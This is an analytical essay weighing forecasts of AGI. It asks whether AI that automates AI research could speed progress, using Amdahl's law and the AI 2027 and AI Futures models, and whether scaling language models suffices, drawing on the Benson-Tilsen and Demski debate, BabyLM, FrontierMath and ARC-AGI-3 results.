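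However, investors may expect language models to be profitable without expecting them to become AGI. If the models stopped improving in 2028 but remained useful to hundreds of millions of workers, investors could still do well. If another approach reached AGI in 2029, the owners of data centres could rent their chips to its developer, while a laboratory that sold only language models might lose most of its customers. Of these two groups, only the laboratory's shareholders depend on the success of language models in particular.

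The spending is evidence that language models will sell well for several years, but it should have little effect on the forecast of someone who already doubts that these models can become AGI.

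## The argument from AI systems that do AI research

Someone who doubts that language models can become AGI may still expect AGI soon, because the models could help researchers find whatever does become AGI. The models would only need to be good at AI research. They could stay poor at law and accounting while speeding up that research, which would eventually produce a method that supplied the missing abilities.

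The best-known versions of this argument come from the AI Futures Project. In them, AI first takes over coding, which lets researchers run experiments faster. It then learns to judge which experiments are worth running, and the faster research leads to AGI. There is good evidence that AI is taking over coding, but much less that it is acquiring good research judgement, and very little about whether it could find a fundamentally new method.

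### How much time a speed-up saves

Suppose people working without AI would need 12 years to find the missing method. If AI makes all their work three times as fast, they need 4 years. If it speeds up only half the work by that much, that half takes 2 years instead of 6, but the other half still takes 6, so they need 8 years. Even if the faster half took no time at all, they would still need 6 years.

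Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies the formula to the 12 years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 6.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 80% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 4.4 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
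| 100% | 4 years | 1.2 years | 0.1 years |

Once AI is ten times as fast at the tasks it can do, extending it to more tasks saves much more time than making it even faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### From automated coding to AGI in *AI 2027*

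*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 its model is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments. But its "research taste", or skill at deciding what to study and which experiments to run, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff.

By March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding was only one of the bottlenecks in the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so they estimate that AI progress overall roughly doubles in speed. OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to build training exercises in research taste. It has a superhuman AI researcher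 by August and, by December, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

The numbers behind the story come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). For each step, they guessed how long people would take without AI's help or more computing power, and then how much faster they would be with AI. They measured the speed-up as the number of weeks of progress without AI that would equal one week with it.

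| Step | Time people alone would need | Speed-up when the step begins | Median date for completing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise about 4 years | 5 times | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | April 2028 |

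The dates are conditional on the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. AGI isn't one of the milestones, but it must arrive no later than superintelligence, because superintelligence would beat people at every kind of cognitive work.

In the first step, the speed-up grows from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. At an intermediate speed-up of 11, four years of work takes about 0.36 years, close to the median of 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations. Four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years.

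The starting value of 5 is a reasoned guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but that researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law alone, that speed-up would make research five times as fast only if coding had taken up about 81% of the time. Their estimate also includes gains from reorganizing research around faster coding, such as being more flexible about which projects to run.

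### Which steps assume new methods

*AI 2027* does not assume that scaling today's language models is enough. Before OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, its partly automated research team makes two algorithmic breakthroughs. One is "neuralese", which lets a model carry forward rich internal information as it reasons, instead of relying mostly on text it writes to itself, as today's models do. The other is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model works at length on a problem, developers train a new model to reach the same result faster, and the cycle repeats.

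The second of these would be an incremental change because it adds to existing training. Neuralese is harder to classify because it changes how the network processes information, but a neuralese model trained mainly on text would still have a lot in common with today's models.

A more fundamental change might be necessary to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the possibilities as follows:

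- There is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one.
- There is a 55% chance that it only needs better training exercises. People would take about two years to produce these, or about five if the training also needed much more computing power.
- There is a 30% chance that researchers must solve a scientific problem, which would take people about five years, with a likely range of 2 to 15.

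The last case matters most to people who doubt language models. Research is harder to check than code, so training an AI to do it might require a new method. A scientist may also have to learn from very few examples, and today's combination of network and training might be inherently bad at that.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a barrier to last years rather than decades because AI research has overcome similar ones. They cite the roughly decade-long progress from AlphaGo, which mastered Go, to EfficientZero, which learned games from far less experience. This is weak evidence because games have clear scores, and because a list of barriers that researchers have overcome leaves out the ones they haven't.

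Their forecast remains short even if AGI needs a new method. If AI made research five times as fast, five years of work would take one year and 15 years of work would take three. If AI made research only 1.5 times as fast, five years of work would take more than three years and 15 years of work would take ten. The size of the speed-up therefore matters at least as much as whether language models need replacing.

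Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible weaknesses of current methods are in learning from experience and learning from few examples. In December 2025 he wasn't sure that AI needed either ability to automate most AI research. He expected that once automation had greatly accelerated that research, new paradigms that provide both would soon follow.

### The current AI Futures model

The group replaced its original calculation with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model has the same basic stages, but it also accounts for growing computing power and for improvements becoming harder to find. The old one implicitly assumed that they didn't. Correcting this, along with other changes, made the median forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later.

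The new model initially predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, and this was its weakest part. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

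A curve from the original *AI 2027* forecast shows why this parameter matters. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings take 45 months (4.5/0.1 = 45), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The group defends this kind of curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish when this will happen, and there was no firm evidence for the 10% figure.

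METR suggested using more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up people's work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made coding speed-up its preferred method, alongside the time horizon and AI companies' revenue. The simplest version of the method subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

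Nobody knows the current speed-up precisely. Kokotajlo drew on a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. He also used a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4, and a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Starting from 1.2 would give a forecast of spring 2029 for an automated coder, and starting from 4 would give autumn 2027.

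All three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. In METR's simpler model, which doesn't separate coding from research taste, AI research reaches 99% automation in about 2032.

Once there is an automated coder, the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take about 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, as explosive acceleration requires. Very fast acceleration is less likely in the August version, because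 it accounts for developers having to train a new model before they benefit from most software improvements.

The model's last step is much less detailed. It uses a rough rule to get from superhuman research to general ability, so we can't use it to predict whether the first AGI would be a language model or something that automated researchers had invented.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

The main objection to the acceleration forecast in *AI 2027* applies Amdahl's law to the later steps. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the forecast's estimates and finds that people alone would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, while the forecast allows about a year. Speed-ups this large require almost every part of the research to get faster. For a 25-fold speed-up, the parts AI can't help with must take up less than 4% of the original time, and for a 250-fold speed-up,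 less than 0.4%. But AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection and replied that AI could more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, even if it couldn't run them any faster. The critic answered that this works if progress is the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, but research has many parts, and being excellent at one doesn't always make up for being slow at another.

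In the comments, one of the forecast's authors said that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks. A superhuman researcher, by definition, has to do everything the company's researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research ability. AI that was brilliant at coding but poor at designing evaluations wouldn't qualify. The critic then accepted that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones.

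This answers the critic's original objection well, but it raises another problem. A more demanding milestone makes a large speed-up more plausible once AI reaches it, but AI is also likely to take longer to get there. The critic still doubted the estimates of how long each step would take, which were mostly guesses. Since the forecast depends on several guesses in a row, we should be less confident in its conclusion than in any one of them.

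Another commenter thought the critic had said too little about computing power. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians could make enormous progress in pure mathematics because they wouldn't need experiments, but as many copies of the best AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips and could spend much of their time waiting for results.

### How much AI research has been automated

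Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that if AI substantially automates more than 50% of this research, forecasters who expect AGI later should reconsider their assumptions.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of this kind, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

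Anthropic is well past the 50% threshold if "substantially" includes collaboration, but only about halfway to it if AI has to lead.

Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 378 detailed categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, using records that outsiders can't see. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but the exact level is uncertain.

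The index also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still have to supervise it.

METR's November estimate of the overall speed-up at Anthropic, between 1.3 and 3 times, is more useful here and is compatible with the staff survey. A fourfold speed-up in coding alone would make research as a whole 1.3 times as fast if coding had made up 31% of the work, and 3 times as fast if it had made up 89%.

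These speed-ups are still well below those in *AI 2027*'s later steps. OpenAI's and Naam's figures for real work also suggest that the automation is far from complete.

The evidence about research judgement is mixed. Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step a person had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found Claude Opus 5 about as good as human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

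But picking a good next step is much easier than picking a good research programme, because the people running the session have already chosen the question. Models did badly when METR gave them the more open-ended task of designing new evaluations. Anthropic doesn't claim to have automated research direction. The Decoder reports that in June the company thought it was on a path where AI makes research far more efficient while people continue to direct it.

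### Whether models can invent what they lack

If language models lack something that general intelligence needs, they may also be unable to invent it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that people have so far found only a few of them, and that language models are poor at producing truly original ones. Evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence only through an enormous, very long search.

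Inventors don't generally need the abilities they are trying to create. Evolution produced intelligence without having any, and the people who built AlphaGo couldn't play Go nearly as well as it did. So a language model that can't remember last week's work might still help design a network that can. It could read the research, write the code for a hundred memory systems and measure how well each one works.

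But the objection is much stronger if the missing ability is originality, because finding a new method requires it. AI could still implement and test ideas, but people would have to come up with them. If coming up with ideas would have taken half of the 12 years in the earlier example, the search would still take at least 6 years.

Demski, who put about a 50% chance on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, agreed that the language models of the time were bad at novel work, but he expected rapid progress anyway for two reasons. Researchers can keep trying after each failure, so they don't need to foresee every obstacle. And language models don't have to match people at everything, as long as they become good enough at research to "take the wheel" and deal with the remaining obstacles themselves.

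An automated lab might partly make up for a lack of originality by testing thousands of mediocre ideas and keeping the few that worked. But small-scale tests could miss an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with computing power, and testing every idea at full scale would cost far too much.

Demski's second reason assumes part of what he needs to show. If originality is necessary to direct the research, models that lack it will remain assistants, however well they code. He has some evidence that progress won't stop there, because developers had already added human feedback and then reasoning training when earlier methods reached their limits. But people made both changes, and neither replaced the language model.

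The objection therefore limits how large a speed-up we should assume, but it doesn't refute the argument. If the missing piece is something like memory, and researchers can recognize a solution in small experiments, AI might make the search several times as fast. If the missing piece is originality, a speed-up of 1.5 times is a more reasonable assumption until people find it.

### What the argument depends on

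This route to AGI relies on language models, at least until they can automate coding. It doesn't require that scaling them be enough to reach AGI, because the automated researchers could invent a successor. It therefore raises P(AGI by T given not S) in the earlier formula, the probability that AGI arrives by T even though scaling language models isn't enough.

Suppose that people working alone would take 12 years on average to find the missing method, with the same chance of finding it each year. They would have a 34% chance of finding it within five years. If AI made the search 1.5 times as fast, the chance would be 46%, and at three times as fast it would be 71%. (These are chances of finding the method. Developers would then need more time to turn it into AGI.)

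If language models fail, the effect on the forecast depends on when and how they fail. If they stopped improving in early 2027, before they could automate coding, that would count against LLM sufficiency and also remove most of the expected speed-up, so the 71% would fall back towards 34%. If they automated coding but then proved unable to do an accountant's job, LLM sufficiency would look doubtful but the speed-up would remain. Someone who expects AGI soon by this route can therefore accept that language models will always have serious weaknesses, as long as those weaknesses don't prevent the models from doing AI research.

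## Whether scaling language models is enough for AGI

Even people who expect AI to speed up its own research disagree about whether language models will themselves become AGI. Critics argue that general intelligence requires abilities that language models lack, and that neither scale nor incremental changes of method will supply them. They most often point to the models' weak originality, need for enormous amounts of text, inability to keep learning after training, and poor understanding of the physical world, and to the limited supply of human writing. Results from 2026 have weakened several of these objections, but mostly on tasks that are short or easy to check.

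The 2025 debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski covers most of the arguments on this question. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. Demski started at about 50% for rapidly self-improving AI and ended the debate at about 30%.

### Extending past success to novel tasks

Demski began by extrapolating from the GPT models. GPT-2 wrote roughly like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn from what people write, so human performance is a natural place for them to stop. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as first stated.

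Demski's second argument was better. He expected laboratories to change their training method again when the current one reached its limits, as they had done twice before. A model that only imitates text can at most match what people can write in large quantities. Human feedback, the first change, raises that limit because people can recognize better answers than they can produce. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the second, raises it again, to whatever a computer can test, which may be far above human performance.

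Benson-Tilsen asked what justified this induction. If the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, someone might infer that a horse-drawn carriage will soon be able to pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented several technologies that had nothing to do with horses. Similarly, he expected AI to keep improving, but thought this would require new ideas. He argued that we would need to know roughly what is missing to predict that those ideas are only a few years away.

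This is a strong objection to inferring LLM sufficiency from a trend, and Demski's own estimates partly support it. He gave at most a 10% chance that AI would surpass people at almost everything by 2030 if developers changed nothing except the size of their training runs, which would grow 568-fold over five years. Most of his optimism therefore depended on further changes of method. LLM sufficiency could still be true if those changes are incremental, as adding human feedback or reasoning training was.

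The disagreement is largely about how many such changes AGI needs, and neither side had direct evidence of the number. Demski observed that they had been arriving about once every two years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is 86%, the chance of at least three is 32%, and the chance of at least five is 5%. So even people who agree about the past should differ on whether to expect AGI soon if some think one more change would be enough and others think it will take five.

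### Originality

Benson-Tilsen uses "originality" to mean working out an idea for oneself, even if somebody else had it first. He argues that children form the concept of a chair mostly on their own and attach the word to it later, whereas language models take the concept from human text. That text also leaves out most of what a model would need in order to learn how people come up with ideas. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs but not the many failed attempts and half-formed hunches that led to them.

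Demski thinks reinforcement learning can partly make up for this. As theorems get harder, a model will eventually have to invent new abstractions in its written reasoning, and training will strengthen the ones that work. He also worries that critics will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do.

In 2025, though, he agreed that the models' record was poor. They explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer models made these errors at least as often, and the errors were harder to spot.

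Mathematics has since provided the best evidence against this objection. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in between Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. But errors in fewer than half of the problems can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

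Language models can now do more than textbook mathematics. However, the people who wrote these problems had already found questions worth asking and knew the answers, so a model could solve all of them without being original in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

Open problems are a better test because there is no known solution to imitate. In 2026, AI working within a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The low success rate doesn't show that AI is less original than mathematicians, since as far as anyone knew they hadn't solved these problems either. Erdős's problems vary widely in difficulty, and some have remained open mainly because few people have tried them. The result shows that models can occasionally solve open problems, and that near-perfect scores on problems with known answers are a poor guide to how often they will.

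In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof rules out the hidden gaps Demski complained about, as long as the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. But a computer can't check whether a theorem is interesting, and mathematicians will need time to decide which of these results matter.

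Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many concepts on their own that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their human colleagues, and probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own. The manuscripts may eventually refute the first prediction, but proving many theorems is not the same as inventing concepts that other people go on to use. METR found in November that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, which is some evidence for the second. Models can now produce new results when someone gives them a precise question, but this hasn't refuted the narrower claim that they are bad at deciding which questions are worth asking.

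### Learning from far less text

Language models need much more text than people do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, and so fewer than 100 million by age 13. Modern language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words.

Models need far more data than people do to learn, which matters for two reasons. First, it is a practical problem wherever data are scarce, such as when a new employee has to learn a firm's habits from a handful of conversations. It is less of a problem for general knowledge, because a developer can train a model once, however inefficiently, and then run millions of copies. Second, Benson-Tilsen sees it mainly as evidence that models lack whatever lets people form and revise concepts quickly. If he is right, more data would only hide the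 deficiency.

Demski once found this persuasive, but changed his mind because of BabyLM, a contest in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child hears. In the main track of the first contest, in 2023, entrants could use up to 100 million words, mostly transcribed or scripted speech, and could train on the same words many times. The table compares the best entry with Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 2 trillion words and word fragments.

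| Test | Weight in total | Best BabyLM entry | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair | 50%, with the row below | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Further pairs, including questions and dialogue | | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding, such as whether one sentence implies another | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Preferring grammatical patterns to superficial ones | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
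| Total | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The small model's victory is less impressive than it looks. Its entire lead comes from the test of grammatical preference, which contributed 0.2 × (0.47 − 0.26) = 0.042, more than the final margin of 0.03. The organizers also removed questions containing words that were rare or absent in the smaller BabyLM collection. Entrants gave their models extra training on each language-understanding task, whereas Llama 2 had to learn those tasks from examples in its input. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that without the extra training, the organizers' own small models did no better than chance on these tasks.

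Demski had said that BabyLM models reached about the level of GPT-2, but Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because that was much worse than current models. Demski answered that if transformers couldn't represent human concepts efficiently, they shouldn't have been able to learn even GPT-2's command of language from so little text. He thought a serious effort might reach GPT-4's level or higher, since the BabyLM entrants had tiny budgets.

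Demski is right that the contest is evidence against a strict limit on what transformers can learn from a small amount of text. But the contest mainly tested grammar, which children master long before they can do most jobs. Grammatical patterns also occur in nearly every sentence, whereas a fact about contract law might occur once in a hundred million words or not at all. The extrapolation to GPT-4 is therefore still a guess.

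Nobody has used the BabyLM contest to show that a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters can reason or plan, and later contests haven't tested this. The fourth contest kept the limits of 10 million and 100 million words and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the entrants as competing on specific tests of syntax.

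A third prediction by Benson-Tilsen would be a fairer test. He doubted that within a few years a model trained on 300 times less data could match the leading models of 2025. He later said that he had meant about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40, so 1,000 or 3,000 times less data would have been closer. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would get 2 billion words. The 2026 results in mathematics don't test this prediction, because the models that achieved them weren't restricted to small amounts of text.

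### The finite stock of human text

Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will run out of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Under a standard rule for efficient training, the amount of text should grow with the square root of computing power, so a training run with 100 times the computing power needs 10 times the text. If developers have only a few times more text than they already use, they can't keep scaling up training on human-written text in the usual way for much longer.

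Benson-Tilsen thinks this undermines the extrapolation of recent progress. Demski had compared AI's capabilities to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the level had risen so quickly because another dam upstream had opened, by which he meant that developers had learned to extract the knowledge in human text. He said that dam was now fully open, and that there might be others, but nobody knew how many or when they would open.

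Progress didn't slow in the following year, though the argument that it would was reasonable. The best time horizon on METR's tasks more than quadrupled between August 2025 and March 2026, as developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. Evidently, progress had at least one other source. But reinforcement learning supplies practice on tasks that a computer can check, so it replaces human text much better in programming and mathematics than in subjects like management or history.

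Developers could also get more out of the text they have. The BabyLM entrants got good results by adjusting the transformer's design and repeating the same words many times, and Demski expects large laboratories to copy such techniques once text becomes scarce. The shortage of text alone is therefore a weak objection to LLM sufficiency, but it becomes stronger when combined with the claim that models learn well only when they have a great deal of text or an automatic test of success.

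### Adapting and remembering

Because a language model's weights stay fixed after training, it can adapt to a new task only using what is in its current input. Demski agrees that this greatly limits what a model can learn after training, but expects longer inputs and better reasoning to compensate. Benson-Tilsen doubts that even continuous training would be enough, because today's training methods are too slow at forming new concepts and revising old ones.

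ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures adaptation but not lasting memory. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The scores below are for environments that the foundation doesn't publish.

| Model | Date | Score |
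|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% in a second set-up, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its input. The higher score isn't comparable with the other models' scores. But Astra had the same weights in both set-ups, so much of its trouble in the standard one probably came from handling information badly during a long session, rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

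Demski expected engineering to fix this kind of weakness. He gave the example of an earlier model, Claude, playing *Pokémon*. It had to keep summarizing its history to make room for new information, so it failed to detect that it was repeating itself.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months contradicts the claim that language models can't adapt to anything unlike their training data. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale, new training methods or practice on similar games. It also doesn't show that models can retain what they learn, because whatever Astra discovers about a game has to fit in its input and doesn't change its weights.

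A job involves far more information than a game. Suppose a model can take in 750,000 words at once, and an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 relevant words a day. The model would run out of room after about 38 working days. It could keep notes and search them, as people do, but an experienced employee has also learned skills and a sense of what matters that are hard to write down. We don't yet know whether good notes can replace this kind of learning, and the 2026 results don't settle it. This problem and judgement about open-ended work are the most serious remaining objections.

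The architecture may also be a limit. A transformer learns efficiently because it can process all the words in a training text at the same time, but the same design limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it has to write something down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that a model may therefore need significant architectural innovation before it can reason its way to new concepts after training. Reasoning models partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Astra's results suggest that this method can achieve more than many people expected, but a game with simple rules may not require concepts as new as those in, say, a scientific revolution.

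### Models of the physical world

According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun rejects language models because he thinks systems that produce text one piece at a time have no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. For example, a child who drops a cup learns something about falling objects that is hard to learn from any number of sentences about cups.

The strongest version of this claim now looks wrong. To do well in an unfamiliar game, a system has to predict what its actions will do and choose a sequence that reaches a goal, so Astra must be able to model and plan to some extent. But the rules of a game are much simpler than the behaviour of cloth, liquids or crowds, so success in games is only weak evidence of how well Astra can model the physical world.

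Being bad at predicting how objects will move might not matter much for AGI as defined here, which covers only cognitive work. Accountants and translators rarely have to make such predictions. But engineers, architects and surgeons planning an operation do, so a system that was very bad at this would fail at part of the work. Language models could still reach AGI, contrary to LeCun's view, even if he is right that they will never control a household robot well.

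Developers can also train language models on images, sound and video, but a result from BabyLM suggests that this may be harder than it sounds. One track let entrants add unlimited non-linguistic data to their 100 million words, and its models tended to do worse overall than those in the track with only 10 million words. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that current architectures aren't designed to use several kinds of input efficiently. The models were small, dated from 2023 and were tested on language, so the result gives LeCun only slight support.

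### Whether flaws can be fixed one by one

Every specific objection so far has a specific reply. An attendee at an earlier live discussion between Benson-Tilsen and Demski thought this was a reason for doubt. If critics can keep naming flaws and optimists can keep suggesting repairs, we should expect more flaws that nobody has identified yet. On this view, a confident forecast of AGI within a few years needs a theory of intelligence that deals with all such flaws in advance.

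Demski's point that researchers can keep trying after each failure is a good reason to think they will eventually succeed, but a poor guide to when. Each repair takes time, and a forecaster who doesn't know how many are left can't say that they will all be finished by 2030.

Benson-Tilsen complained instead that the repairs would produce systems that did more and more tasks without becoming more creative, because developers would be fixing the wrong thing. Evolution selected human brains by how well people did over whole lifetimes, whereas AI training mostly rewards success on short tasks. Benchmarks have the same bias, since useful ones need tasks that are short, similar and easy to score. He therefore expected AI to be unusually good at whatever developers can test quickly.

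The history of the ARC tests is consistent with both views. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI but 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when the newer test came out. Its high score on the first test didn't reflect a general ability to handle novelty. But developers then made most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, so this weakness was short-lived.

One commenter on the debate considered language models' poor agency a stronger objection than their poor creativity. At the time, Claude couldn't run a vending-machine business without making terrible decisions. The commenter agreed that time horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. Less than a year later, time horizons had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks. But Naam's figures for real work at Google and OpenAI are still in minutes (at the stricter 80% success rate), so whether the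 condition has been met depends on which tasks count as realistic.

These cases suggest that developers can usually fix a flaw once there is a test that scores it clearly. They are much weaker evidence about flaws that nobody knows how to score, such as poor judgement about which research to pursue. LLMs could plausibly be enough for AGI if the flaws that must be fixed to reach it are mainly ones that can be scored. If many of them can't be, fast progress on benchmarks could continue for years without bringing AGI much closer.

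### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

DeepMind has to decide what kind of AI to make safe, so its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future. The paper considers two ways this assumption could be false.

The paper argues that growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven progress so far, can plausibly continue until 2030, and will probably keep producing more capable systems. It makes this argument in response to the possibility that progress will stall before AI becomes dangerous.

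Alternatively, a new paradigm might replace the current one. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this:

- The current paradigm has a large lead in equipment and trained researchers.
- While it keeps working, companies have little incentive to fund riskier alternatives.
- In April 2025 no alternative, mature or otherwise, came close to matching it.

The paper says the third reason isn't decisive, because history contains many paradigm shifts. It also mentions, as a counterargument to the second reason, that the rising cost of training gives companies an incentive to look for a cheaper approach.

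This assumption is a sensible basis for planning, but it is only modest evidence that scaling language models is enough for AGI, because it could hold even if language models failed completely as a route to AGI. The paper defines the current paradigm broadly, to include any approach that uses large amounts of computing power for learning and search, with whatever algorithmic innovations make them more efficient. AlphaZero, which taught itself Go without any human text, fits this definition, and LeCun's design most likely would too. The paper's examples of a real change of paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains.

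The first two reasons for doubting a replacement also depend on language models continuing to improve. While they do, a better approach might struggle to attract money. If they stopped improving, investors would have more reason to fund alternatives, and a new approach could use many of the same chips and researchers. The argument makes it more likely that the first AGI will use deep learning, and somewhat more likely that it will be a language model, but it doesn't show that language models have everything they need for AGI.

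### What would count against each side

Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence on whether language models are enough for AGI will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Much better performance than earlier models on truly unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long projects would make it more likely that they are enough, and flat or unreliable performance would make it less likely. Higher scores on existing kinds of benchmark won't settle the question, since both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody yet has a good way to distinguish real generalization from a sophisticated recombination of familiar material.

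Some more specific results would count heavily against the sceptics. One would be a language model that chose its own research questions and produced concepts that mathematicians or scientists adopted. Another would be a model that worked at a firm for six months and improved as much as a good new employee, using only notes or incremental changes to its training. A model that matched the best systems of 2025 after training on only a few billion words would refute Benson-Tilsen's third prediction and much of the case that language models learn in a fundamentally inferior way.

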